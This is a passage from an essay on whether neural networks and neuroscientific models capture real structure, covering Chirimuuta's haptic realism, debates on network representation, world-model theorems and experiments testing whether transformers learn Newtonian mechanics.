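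This view explains how a model can succeed while departing from the facts. An idealisation, such as a frictionless surface, is a deliberate falsehood that makes a model usable. Chirimuuta, in *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, says that idealisations help scientists isolate the few causes that people want to control. A realist who expects the best theories to describe nature exactly as it is would have to call these models defective, even though they work.

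### Reflexes, simple cells and edges

Around 1900, many physiologists hoped to explain behaviour as a combination of reflexes, which are fixed responses to particular stimuli. Charles Sherrington studied reflexes in dogs whose spinal cords he had cut off from the brain. When he rubbed such a dog's flank, its hind leg scratched in much the same way each time. In an intact dog, the response depends on what else the animal is doing. Sherrington himself called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction".

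Chirimuuta cites the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who objected that operations like Sherrington's show an animal in a pathological state. After the surgeon separates one part of the nervous system from the rest, the theorist describes the whole system as made of separate parts. Burnston (2024) recounts in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted* that opponents of the theory also denied that reactions found in the spinal cord could explain the whole brain. Yet the theory predicted what happened in the laboratory, because physiologists had prepared animals in which it was nearly true.

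The "simple cell" is a later example. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, recording from anaesthetised cats around 1960, found cells in the visual cortex that respond best to a bar of light at one angle and in one place. Light in one strip of the visual field makes such a cell fire more, and light in the strips beside it makes the cell fire less. Hubel and Wiesel called these cells simple because they could roughly predict the response by adding up the effects. Later researchers described the strips with a formula called a Gabor function:

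$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the distance across the strips, $y$ is the distance along them, $\sigma$ sets the size of the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the width of the strips. Light excites the cell where $g$ is positive and inhibits it where $g$ is negative. Multiplying the brightness at each point by $g$ and adding up the results gives the predicted response.

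Critics complained that researchers had discovered these cells mainly in animals that were anaesthetised or inactive. In awake mice, running can roughly double how strongly cells in the visual cortex respond to the same image. Which cells count as simple also depends on what researchers measure. In a standard test, they show a cat moving stripes and score each cell by how much its firing rises and falls with each stripe, relative to its average firing. The scores fall into two clusters, one of simple cells and one of "complex" cells, which respond to a bar anywhere in their patch. But when Nicholas Priebe and colleagues measured the voltage inside the cells in 2004, the scores formed a continuous spread. A cell fires only when its voltage passes a threshold, and that threshold turns the continuous spread into two clusters.

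This looks like good evidence for Chirimuuta's view, since whether there are two kinds of cell seems to depend on how one looks. But a realist can reasonably reply that the cells further along receive the firing and not the voltage, so the two clusters affect what happens inside the cat even when no one is recording. Researchers chose which of two existing patterns to look for.

Chirimuuta's discussion of edge detection raises the same issue. David Marr and Shimon Ullman proposed in 1981 that certain cells between a cat's eye and its cortex calculate

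$$R = \nabla^2 G * I$$

where $I$ is the image, $G$ is a bell-shaped blur, the star means applying one to the other, and $\nabla^2$ measures how the value at a point differs from the values around it. The result has a positive peak on one side of an edge and a negative peak on the other. Because the formula is linear, swapping light for dark changes the signs of the peaks but not their sizes. The recordings that Marr and Ullman used don't have this symmetry, since the cells responded more to a light edge on a grey background than to a dark one. Marr ignored the difference. Chirimuuta points out that he could have treated it as part of the signal and chosen another formula.

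She concludes that we should read the formula as an analogy. On her reading, the brain is like a computer that calculates this function, in respects that interest the scientist, but the function isn't a structure that was there before Marr described it. The analogy seems right, but it doesn't follow that the structure wasn't already there. Peaks that appear at edges are a regularity in the recordings, even if the formula fits them imperfectly. Under Dennett's test, a pattern can be real despite noise, and two scientists can find different real patterns in the same data. Marr could therefore have chosen what to ignore without creating the pattern, although his success doesn't show that the brain uses his formula.

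The argument applies only partly to neural networks. Marr needed a formula that people could understand, whereas a network with millions of weights could fit the difference between light and dark edges without anyone deciding whether that difference matters. But people still choose and prepare the data. AlphaFold2, for example, learned mostly from proteins that experimenters had purified and crystallised, in conditions very different from those in a living cell.

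### The belief that the world is simple underneath

Many scientists think the opposite of Chirimuuta, that the world looks messy but runs on simple mathematical rules. The physicist Eugene Wigner's 1960 essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, is a classic statement of the evidence. Wigner noted that Newton could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4%, yet it turned out to be accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a percent. Quantum mechanics is a more striking example. Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan developed its equations from a few simple problems. Physicists then applied them to helium, where Heisenberg's original rules made no sense, and calculated its lowest energy to about one part in ten million.

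Formal idealism does not easily explain the helium result. If scientists had shaped the pattern to suit problems they already knew, it is hard to see why it would fit a new one so precisely. But Wigner was more careful than people who cite him often are. He observed that physicists look for laws only in the regular part of nature and leave the rest to "initial conditions", such as where the planets started. He also listed false theories that gave amazingly accurate results, including Ptolemy's epicycles and Niels Bohr's early model of the atom.

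The AI researcher François Chollet gave the idea a more general form in talks in 2024, under the name "kaleidoscope hypothesis". A kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few bits of coloured glass. Chollet suggests that the world is similar, so that its apparent novelty comes from recombining a small number of basic elements, and that intelligence consists largely of extracting these elements from experience and reusing them. If he is right, a network that predicts well in unfamiliar conditions may have found some of the bits of glass. (Chollet doubted that making networks larger would be enough to find them.)

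Chirimuuta regards the belief that nature is simple and intelligible as essentially theological, left over from a time when people thought God had designed nature to make sense. That may explain why scientists hold the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. Her better argument is that making things simple takes a lot of work. Physicists do best with systems that they can isolate, or that are nearly isolated already, like the planets, but a neuron in a living brain is neither kind of system.

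The two sides are partly talking about different levels of description. The Game of Life has simple rules, but a large and disorderly grid may have no simple description above the level of cells. Likewise, the brain could obey simple physics without neurons following any simple laws. Wigner's examples support simple rules at the lowest level, while Chollet's argument requires reusable simplicity at the levels where people and networks make predictions. Biology has some simplicity of this kind. Nearly all organisms translate the same three-letter units of DNA into the same amino acids, and biologists did not create this regularity by simplifying the facts for convenience. How much of the brain has similar regularities is an empirical question that its complexity alone doesn't answer.

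### Critics of haptic realism

The philosopher Zoe Drayson disputes the inference from complexity to anti-realism. According to Haueis in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, she replies that a realist can accept convoluted theories and irregular models, as long as they provide knowledge of a world independent of the mind. Chirimuuta's book acknowledges one such realist, Nancy Cartwright, but treats her as an exception. Drayson's reply is especially relevant to neural networks, which are among the most convoluted and irregular models. If human theories are too simple to be true, networks may not have that problem.

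Drayson also separates how scientists acquire knowledge from whether it is true. In 1856 the chemist William Perkin was trying to make quinine when he produced a purple dye, and his purpose did not affect the dye's chemical structure. Chirimuuta holds that research goes through repeated cycles of intervention and response, after which nobody can separate the scientist's contribution from the world's. This is too strong as a general claim. Researchers recorded from awake animals and discovered how anaesthesia had affected their picture of the visual cortex. Scientists may never remove every such influence, but they can identify some by changing the method.

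Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues question Chirimuuta's neutrality about what exists. Her haptic realism relies on scientists interacting with brains, and interaction is causal. If causal relations don't depend on the mind, scientists seem to know at least some of the world's structure as it is. If they do, it is unclear how interaction puts scientists in touch with anything outside themselves. The same problem affects neurons, which brains literally contain in one sense and which are ideal patterns in another. In her book, Chirimuuta says that the world is not formless and that scientific knowledge has a basis beyond the scientist. That rules out an extreme idealism but doesn't settle which claims about neurons to take literally. Burnston finds a related inconsistency in Chirimuuta's flat claims that the brain is not a computer and that computers could not be conscious, since on her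 own view such claims can only come from within some simplifying framework.

A friendlier disagreement concerns cognitive representations, the states that neuroscientists describe as standing for things in an animal's surroundings. Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, agrees with Chirimuuta that this description borrows from public representations such as maps and words, and that the analogy is imperfect. He gives three reasons for being more of a realist about them:

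- Philosophers broadly agree that what a state represents depends on its causal relations and its function, though they still dispute the details.
- Talk of representation is not mainly a simplification. To explain how an animal responds to something distant, one has to describe how its internal states relate to that thing, so leaving out the steps in between is part of answering the question.
- Representations appear in so many successful explanations that a cautious realism about them is more reasonable than neutrality.

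Chirimuuta agreed about the purpose of leaving out the intermediate steps. She objects to explaining representation in terms of supposedly more basic sciences, a project she thinks has held back the study of the mind by making physics the standard. She would rather treat representation as a basic notion that needs no such support, and added that she is a realist at heart. Coelho Mollo replied that current accounts of representation draw on research into learning and neural development and have little to do with physics. He also thinks that success is compatible with gross distortion, since the world is too complex for science to proceed without distorting it.

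They now disagree about fairly little, since both think that models distort the brain and that the brain constrains which models work. Coelho Mollo takes explanatory success as a reason to think that representations capture central features of how cognition works, which is a small-scale version of the no-miracles argument. Assessing it therefore requires an estimate of how often a badly distorted idea would be just as fruitful. This happens at least sometimes, because reflex theory was badly distorted and still guided productive research for decades.

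### Whether the parts of a network stand for anything

In a traditional model, the symbols have meanings. The equation for a weight bouncing on a spring, for instance, is

$$m\ddot{x} + c\dot{x} + kx = 0$$

where $x$ is the weight's position and the dots mean rates of change, $m$ is its mass, $c$ describes the friction and $k$ the stiffness of the spring. Someone who wonders what more friction would do can increase $c$. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, says that researchers do not use the weights of a neural network in this way. He allows that the network's whole function may represent something about the system that supplied the data, but only in a limited sense.

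A very small network makes the difference clearer. Its two inputs are each 0 or 1, and its output is

$$y = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2) - 2\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$$

Suppose the inputs are two switches on a staircase, where 1 means up, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. The formula predicts the light perfectly. It is also easy to interpret, because the first term counts the switches that are up and the second cancels that count when both are up. But nothing in the wiring counts switches, so this interpretation is correct for the network but not for the staircase.

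In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) calls these two kinds of interpretation model-directed and world-directed, and thinks researchers often slide from one to the other. He disagrees with the view that networks represent nothing. He thinks a network represents a target because its inputs and outputs stand for measurable quantities. But he denies that anyone has good reason to think its units or layers stand for parts of that target.

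Duede places models on a scale. Near one end is linear regression, which might predict a crop from rainfall and fertiliser, with one number for the extra yield per millimetre of rain. At the other end are highly idealised models such as lattice gases, which represent a fluid as points hopping between positions on a grid in discrete steps. A lattice gas can reproduce the large-scale flow of water, but it would be wrong to infer that water moves on a grid. Duede puts neural networks at this end too.

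One of Duede's examples is a network that Dipendra Jha and colleagues trained to predict how much energy materials release or absorb when they form. Its first layer seemed to group chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. Jha and colleagues inferred that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that this assumes, without showing, that each layer builds more complex concepts out of simpler ones. He thinks pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on are no better evidence. Networks often rely on things like the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs, though a map that highlights an eagle's beak and eyes may look convincing.

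He also considers the idea that networks spread information over all their units. If every weight contributes to every content, then "only the entire function" represents anything. Any single unit's contribution would be an accident of training, since adding one example or changing the number of training rounds could alter it.

This is a good argument against assigning meanings to individual units, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of meaningful parts. Two maps can show the same street in different grid squares, and two networks could encode the same property along different directions in their activation spaces. Interventions can show that a network uses such a direction, but, as with the staircase, they can't show what it stands for outside the network.

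### Networks as toy models

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2023 that critics expect too much resemblance between a model and its target. Scientists already learn from toy models, which are extremely simple and barely resemble their targets. In 1971, for example, the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of counter on a board and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The board ended up segregated even when the counters needed only a modest share of similar neighbours. No city works like this, with free moves and no discrimination by institutions, but the model still supports the true and useful claim that mild preferences can make a city prone to segregation.

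Sullivan draws on the philosopher James Nguyen's account, in which a model represents its target if a suitable translation key turns facts about the model into claims about the target. For Schelling's board, the key turns "this board must become segregated" into the weaker claim "a city like this is susceptible to segregation". Someone who knows to invert the colours back can get the same information about a face from a photograph with inverted colours as from an ordinary one. So it doesn't matter much that a network for diagnosing skin cancer works on pictures shrunk to 299 pixels square, or that it manipulates numbers in a way no dermatologist does. Researchers could work out which features of a picture influenced the diagnosis and translate those into a claim about moles.

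The key can be hard to find. Schelling's readers can see why his counters separate, so they know which conclusions apply to cities. For a large network, researchers need a second model to identify which features mattered, and that model contains idealisations of its own. Sullivan acknowledges that the right key may be unknown. Some keys must also be ruled out, because if any key is allowed, Newman's problem returns and even a random network represents moles.

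### Five entitlements

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, agrees with Sullivan that idealisation matters but thinks her account describes something people rarely do with networks. Scientists using a toy model divide it into parts, take those parts to stand for features of the target, and reason from the parts to the features. With a network, they mostly run it and read off the answer. Kieval calls this the bare form of surrogative inference, in which someone infers from the model's output P that C is true of the target.

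Some philosophers think that a real relation, such as similarity, must support this inference. Kieval argues that these philosophers must deny that networks are representations, because on their accounts the relation depends on shared conventions for interpreting a model's parts, and networks have none. Others hold a "deflationary" view, on which representation is nothing more than justified inference. Kieval takes a detailed version of this view from Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord (2022), who say that scientists must secure five entitlements before they can infer something about the world from a model.

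Two networks that Samuel Greydanus and colleagues compared in 2019 are convenient for trying these out. Both learn how a pendulum moves from examples of its angle $q$ and momentum $p$. The generic network directly outputs how fast each is changing. The other, a Hamiltonian neural network, outputs a single number $H$, and a fixed calculation from classical mechanics turns it into the rates of change:

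$$\dot{q} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot{p} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

In mechanics, $H$ is the pendulum's total energy. The design guarantees that $H$ stays constant as the predicted pendulum swings, whatever the weights are, because

$$\dot{H} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\,\dot{q} + \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\,\dot{p} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

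Nothing stops the generic network's pendulum from slowly gaining or losing energy, and over long runs it does.

| Entitlement | What scientists must secure | Generic network | Hamiltonian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | A way of getting a result out of the model | It calculates the motion | It calculates $H$, then the motion |
| Characterisation | A reading of the model's parts in light of what they know about the target | Only the inputs and outputs have one | $H$ stands for energy, but the weights have no reading |
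| Relevance | Grounds for thinking that the model, read this way, can answer their question | Adequate for short forecasts | Adequate for longer ones if friction is negligible |
| Measurement | Sound data and sound ways of setting the model's values | Depends on the recordings | Depends on the same recordings |
| No defeaters | No facts that refute the conclusion or undercut its support | Drifting energy undercuts long forecasts | Friction would undercut them |

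Kieval thinks that users of generic networks can often secure relevance and measurement through their choices of data and design. They obviously have derivation, but they lack characterisation. If all five entitlements are necessary, generic networks fail to represent their targets. One could drop the requirement and count any inference as representation, but Kieval worries that the word would then mean almost nothing. A network's forecast can represent tomorrow's weather whether or not the network itself represents the atmosphere.

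Kieval's solution is "indirect characterisation". Researchers may not be able to interpret what a network has learned, but they can use their knowledge of the target to restrict what it can learn. The Hamiltonian network is a favourable example because the theory also gives one of the network's numbers a direct meaning. Kieval himself mentions AlphaFold2, whose design enforces the triangle inequality. In such cases, he argues, researchers have some reason to believe that the network's internal states track general features of the target, even if they can't say what each state means.

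The restriction has to suit the target, as Kieval says. A real pendulum loses energy to friction, and a network that must conserve energy will get this wrong however much data it has. Built-in theory helps only to the extent that the theory is right, and researchers are most eager to use networks where they lack a good theory.

Kieval also wavers between two conclusions. The first is that networks function as scientific representations only if their designers built in relevant theory, and the second is that built-in theory gives stronger grounds for trusting what a network has learned. The second seems clearly right. The first has an odd consequence, because a generic network could in principle learn to calculate exactly the same motions as the Hamiltonian one, yet only the Hamiltonian one would count as a representation. That makes sense if representation is about what users are entitled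 to infer, but then whether a network counts as a representation doesn't settle whether it tracks structure. Researchers can also get grounds for trust after training, as Hakim and Masanam did when they disturbed Pangu-Weather's atmosphere and checked whether the effects were realistic.

### What scientists can learn from an opaque model

People may still learn something about the world from a network they can't read. Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is what usually limits their understanding, rather than the model's complexity. Link uncertainty is fairly low for the skin cancer network, because doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. It is high for a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski described in 2018. Given photographs of a gay man and a straight man from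 a dating site, the network picked out the gay man 81% of the time. Wang and Kosinski linked this result to a theory that hormones before birth affect the shape of the face. Critics pointed out that glasses, grooming and camera angles could also explain it. Until independent evidence favours one explanation, such a model shows at most how something could work.

But low link uncertainty isn't always enough. Akhila Narla and colleagues, who included some of the skin cancer network's developers, reported in 2018 that one of their algorithms was more likely to call a mole malignant if the picture included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. The medical evidence linked appearance to cancer, but it couldn't show which parts of the appearance the algorithm used. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart made the general point against Sullivan in 2022. They granted that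 an opaque network can provide understanding in a weak sense, but argued that explaining a phenomenon with a network requires understanding the network better than anyone currently does.

Boge describes the opposite problem to the ruler. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended movements, and researchers use his name for networks that succeed through irrelevant cues. An "actually smart Hans" would be a network that succeeds by picking up real, general features of the data that nobody has a concept for yet. People could then predict a phenomenon without knowing what to look for in it. Duede asks why anyone should believe in contents that humans couldn't interpret even in principle. Boge's problem doesn't require such contents, since a feature that nobody has a concept for today may become intelligible later.

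Neuroscientists already face a version of this difficulty when they use artificial networks as models of the brain, because they are using one opaque system to understand another. According to Burnston, Chirimuuta suggests that they might settle for a kind of understanding that requires only the ability to predict observable patterns. Burnston objects that she assumes the networks are unintelligible, although researchers are trying to find shorter descriptions of them.

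Earthquake research shows how useful a shorter description can be. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would occur from the changes in stress that a large earthquake causes in the surrounding rock. The network's AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the standard stress criterion and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with simple physical quantities and found that one of them, the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the predictions. Without interpreting the network's weights, they had learned that the standard criterion was missing something and had found a candidate to replace it.

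A year later Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's accuracy with a single unit that had two adjustable numbers instead of 13,451. When they replaced stress with the distance from the rupture and the average amount the fault had slipped, the AUC was still about 0.85. The network had helped seismologists find a much simpler rule, but they could not tell from its accuracy whether aftershocks depend on shear stress or on something else that also fades with distance.

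## Whether accurate prediction requires the right law

Accurate predictions for one set of earthquakes could not show what aftershocks depend on, but broader kinds of success can show more. Several theorems give conditions under which a system needs information about how its environment works in order to succeed. Experiments with simulated planets show how accurate a network can be without meeting any of these conditions.

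### Success when the environment changes

Storms tend to follow when a barometer falls. A forecaster who has only seen barometer readings and weather can predict storms well without knowing whether the barometer causes the storm or a drop in air pressure causes both. But if somebody pushes the needle down by hand, a forecaster who thinks the barometer causes storms will wrongly expect one.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe an environment as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probability of each effect given its direct causes. A decision-maker sees part of the environment and makes a choice, and the score depends on the choice and the environment. In forecasting, the choice is the forecast. Someone then changes the environment, perhaps by fixing a variable at one value or by picking at random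 between several such changes, and tells the decision-maker what has changed.

The theorem requires that the choice doesn't influence the parts of the environment that affect the score, and that no single way of choosing is best in every environment. Above all, the decision-maker must choose as well as possible after every change of this kind, to any variable. In almost all such environments, the choices then determine the causal diagram and its probabilities for every variable that affects the score. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average. If the choices fall slightly short of the best, they determine an approximate diagram, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

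The idea of the proof is to find the point at which the best choice flips. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to give a patient an antibiotic. Giving it to an infected patient is worth 1, giving it to an uninfected patient is worth −1, and withholding it is worth 0. The patient comes from a damp ward with probability $q$, and otherwise from a ward where nobody is infected. If a share $p$ of the patients in the damp ward are infected, the antibiotic is worth on average

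$$qp - (1 - qp) = 2qp - 1$$

The best doctor therefore starts to prescribe when $q$ passes $1/(2p)$. An observer who sees the doctor start at $q = 0.625$ can work out that $p$, the share infected, is 0.8 without seeing any test results. If someone then dries out the ward and the doctor starts at $q = 0.83$ instead, the observer can work out that the share infected has fallen to 0.6, and therefore that damp causes infections. A doctor who gets every such case right must somehow already have this information.

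Ordinary test data contain none of these changes, so a high score on them doesn't show that a system meets the theorem's conditions. The networks that kept putting ligands into spoiled protein pockets score well on benchmarks but fail tests that include such changes. Richens and Everitt expect that a system that copes with fewer changes must still have learned part of the causal diagram, but they don't prove which part.

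### Success at many goals

A system might instead face one unchanging environment and many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. An action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and the agent can always see which state it is in. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

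Under these conditions, an observer can use the agent's choices to estimate each probability with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.5, the goals have up to 201 steps, and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.05. Longer goals and better agents make the estimate more accurate.

The proof again uses the point where the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. Before pressing it ten times, an agent must commit to one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. With $k = 6$, the second outcome has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent picks it. With $k = 7$, the first has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. An observer who knows only where the agent switched can infer that the door opens between about 65%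 and 74% of the time. With 100 presses, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%. A worse agent's switch is less informative, because an agent whose chance of success only has to be half the best possible could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

The goals have to extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals even when its choices put no limit on these probabilities. Such choices show at most which action works better, not how likely either is to work.

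They also tested agents that didn't meet the theorem's conditions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed some goals completely at every goal length tested. The probabilities recovered from their choices were still fairly accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show that the original condition is hard to meet. They prove that if an agent is imperfect and its choices depend only on the present state and the goal, no fixed $\delta$ below 1 covers goals of every length, because small faults compound. For example, an agent that is 1% worse than the best at a single step has only about 5% of the best possible chance at a goal that needs this step 300 times. They therefore check one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone,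 and get a tighter limit on the error. However, their procedure compares the agent's implied probability with the true one, so whoever uses it must already know the true probability.

The implications for the inside of a system are less clear. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities, and they say their theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes such a model, not that the agent uses it. An enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in the table calculates how often the door opens. A network that handles far more goals than it has room to list can't be such a table, so it probably exploits something the goals share, but that argument rests on the network's size and is separate from the theorem.

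A network that makes forecasts satisfies this definition even more easily, because accurate probabilities for the next state already count as a world model, whether they come from Newton's law or from a list of what usually follows what. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent can plan perfectly with such probabilities without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Coping with a changed environment requires that knowledge, so it is stronger evidence than planning that a system tracks real structure.

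### When training recovers hidden variables

Low error on a single task can be enough to show that the variables behind the data are recoverable from a network's activations, if one assumes more about how the data were generated. Suppose a few hidden variables, such as an object's size and position, determine every picture in a collection, and a network is trained to name the objects from the pictures alone. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that under certain conditions the network's activations just before the final step are a linear function of the hidden variables. The network might represent, for example, the sum and difference of size and position rather than each separately, but weighted sums of its activations would recover the original variables.

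They assume that different hidden values never produce the same picture. They also assume that each kind of object has a typical point on a sphere of hidden values, and that examples scatter around it in a particular bell-shaped way. There must be enough kinds of object, and their typical points must be well spread out. Training must also reach the lowest loss possible for any network.

The proof compares odds. Write $z$ for the hidden variables, $v_c$ for the typical point of class $c$, and $\kappa$ for how tightly examples cluster around it. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm of the true odds between classes $c$ and $c'$ is $\kappa(v_c - v_{c'})\cdot z$. The network computes its own odds from its activations $f(x)$, its final weights $w_c$ for each class and a scale factor $\beta$. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, so for every pair of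 classes

$$\beta\,(w_c - w_{c'})\cdot f(x) = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c'})\cdot z$$

Each pair contributes an equation that is linear in both $f(x)$ and $z$. With enough different classes, $f(x)$ must be a linear function of $z$.

In simulations by Reizinger and colleagues with five hidden variables and 100 classes, weighted sums of a network's activations recovered the variables with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.82 with 20 hidden variables. It fell to 0.65 when the examples of each class lay very close together, although this should make the classes easier to tell apart. In that case, a network can presumably classify nearly every example correctly while representing little of the variation within each class. In photographs of a robot arm, the correlation between true and recovered values was 0.83 and 0.71 for the two coordinates of the arm's position, compared with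 0.14 and 0.44 using raw pixels.

The theorem explains how a network can learn about variables that nobody labelled. But it requires the network to give exactly the right probability for every class on every picture, which is far more demanding than getting the top answer right. It also assumes that the world contains such variables, arranged in a convenient way, so it can't be evidence that they exist. Finally, it covers a network's variables but not its laws, so a network could recover every planet's position perfectly and still contain nothing about gravity.

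### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues tested directly whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. In solar systems it had never seen, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

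Scientists who know the right theory can generalise from very few examples, so Vafa and colleagues checked how the network generalised. Their "inductive bias probe" has five steps:

1. Choose a description of the system's state. For orbits, this is the list of masses, relative positions and relative velocities that Newton's laws require.
2. Invent 100 small tasks. In each task, the right answer is a different random weighted sum of the numbers in that list, and there are 100 examples to learn from.
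3. Train a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. Give all the copies the same new orbits and record their answers.
5. For many pairs of orbits, measure how similar the copies' answers are. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

If the network generalises according to the state, it should give nearly the same answers for orbits in nearly the same state, and usually not for orbits in very different states. It did badly on both tests.

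The same thing happened with Othello, a board game in which players place tiles on an eight-by-eight grid. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and more than 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. For Othello, the probe gives one score for treating identical boards alike and another for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained version scored 0.71 and 0.84. Further tests showed that the networks relied on which moves were legal, which is all they need to predict a legal move, rather than on the full board. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong one, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

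The networks may have contained information about the board despite these low scores. With more examples to learn from, the transformer trained on games correctly identified which player had more tiles 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the version not trained on games. The probe measures what a network relies on when it has only 100 examples, and the network may contain much more information that it doesn't use in that case.

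### The force laws

The most striking result came from gravitational force, which is simple to calculate from the state. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits, to describe its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies:

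| Sample | Formula for the network's predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\dfrac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas. Those for Galaxies 2 and 5 don't include distance, and they hardly vary, because the cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1. They look more like the output of a search that found no pattern than like different laws of gravity.

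This version of the test was also harder for the network than for the oracle. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because a heavier planet needs proportionally more force to move in the same way, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data, but they gave the oracle the masses directly. The network also failed a fairer test on our own solar system, where they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses.

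The oracle predicts a force by finding the two known cases with the most similar states and combining their forces. It contains no law of gravity, yet symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its answers in all five samples. So if the network had passed this test, the result would have shown that the network had the right variables, but it might still not have contained the law.

Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three leading language models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force values for ten of them, without being told that the values were forces, and had to supply the rest. Most of the results were poor. Their training text certainly included Newton's law, so a system can contain a law in one form and fail to apply it in another.

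Keyon Vafa and colleagues had already found a similar gap in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The transformers nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist, and they did worse when forced to take detours. These failures may depend partly on the transformers' design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the experiment with 48 layers instead of 12 and reports that the extra depth helped substantially, while making the layers wider did almost nothing. It also changed the test so that the routes required no more planning ahead than those in training, since a network may know the streets and still plan badly.

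### Kepler's network and Newton's

Liu and colleagues asked why the orbit network had failed and how to fix it. They added three inductive biases, none of them specific to gravity.

Liu and colleagues call one of these spatial smoothness. The original network had to learn from scratch which of its 7,000 bins were next to each other, and it learned this badly. They studied the problem with simple waves and found that the error in the internal map grew with the number of bins and shrank with the amount of data. By their formula, twice as many bins require a little more than twice the data for an equally good map. One can instead give the network the coordinates as plain numbers, so that nearby points start out close together.

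When a network that predicts plain numbers feeds its own predictions back in as inputs, small errors grow. The simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this error growth by forcing every prediction onto a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

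These two changes produced accurate orbits, but still no precise representation of force. That required temporal locality, which means limiting how far back the network can look. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on the last two, if the time step $\Delta t$ is short:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

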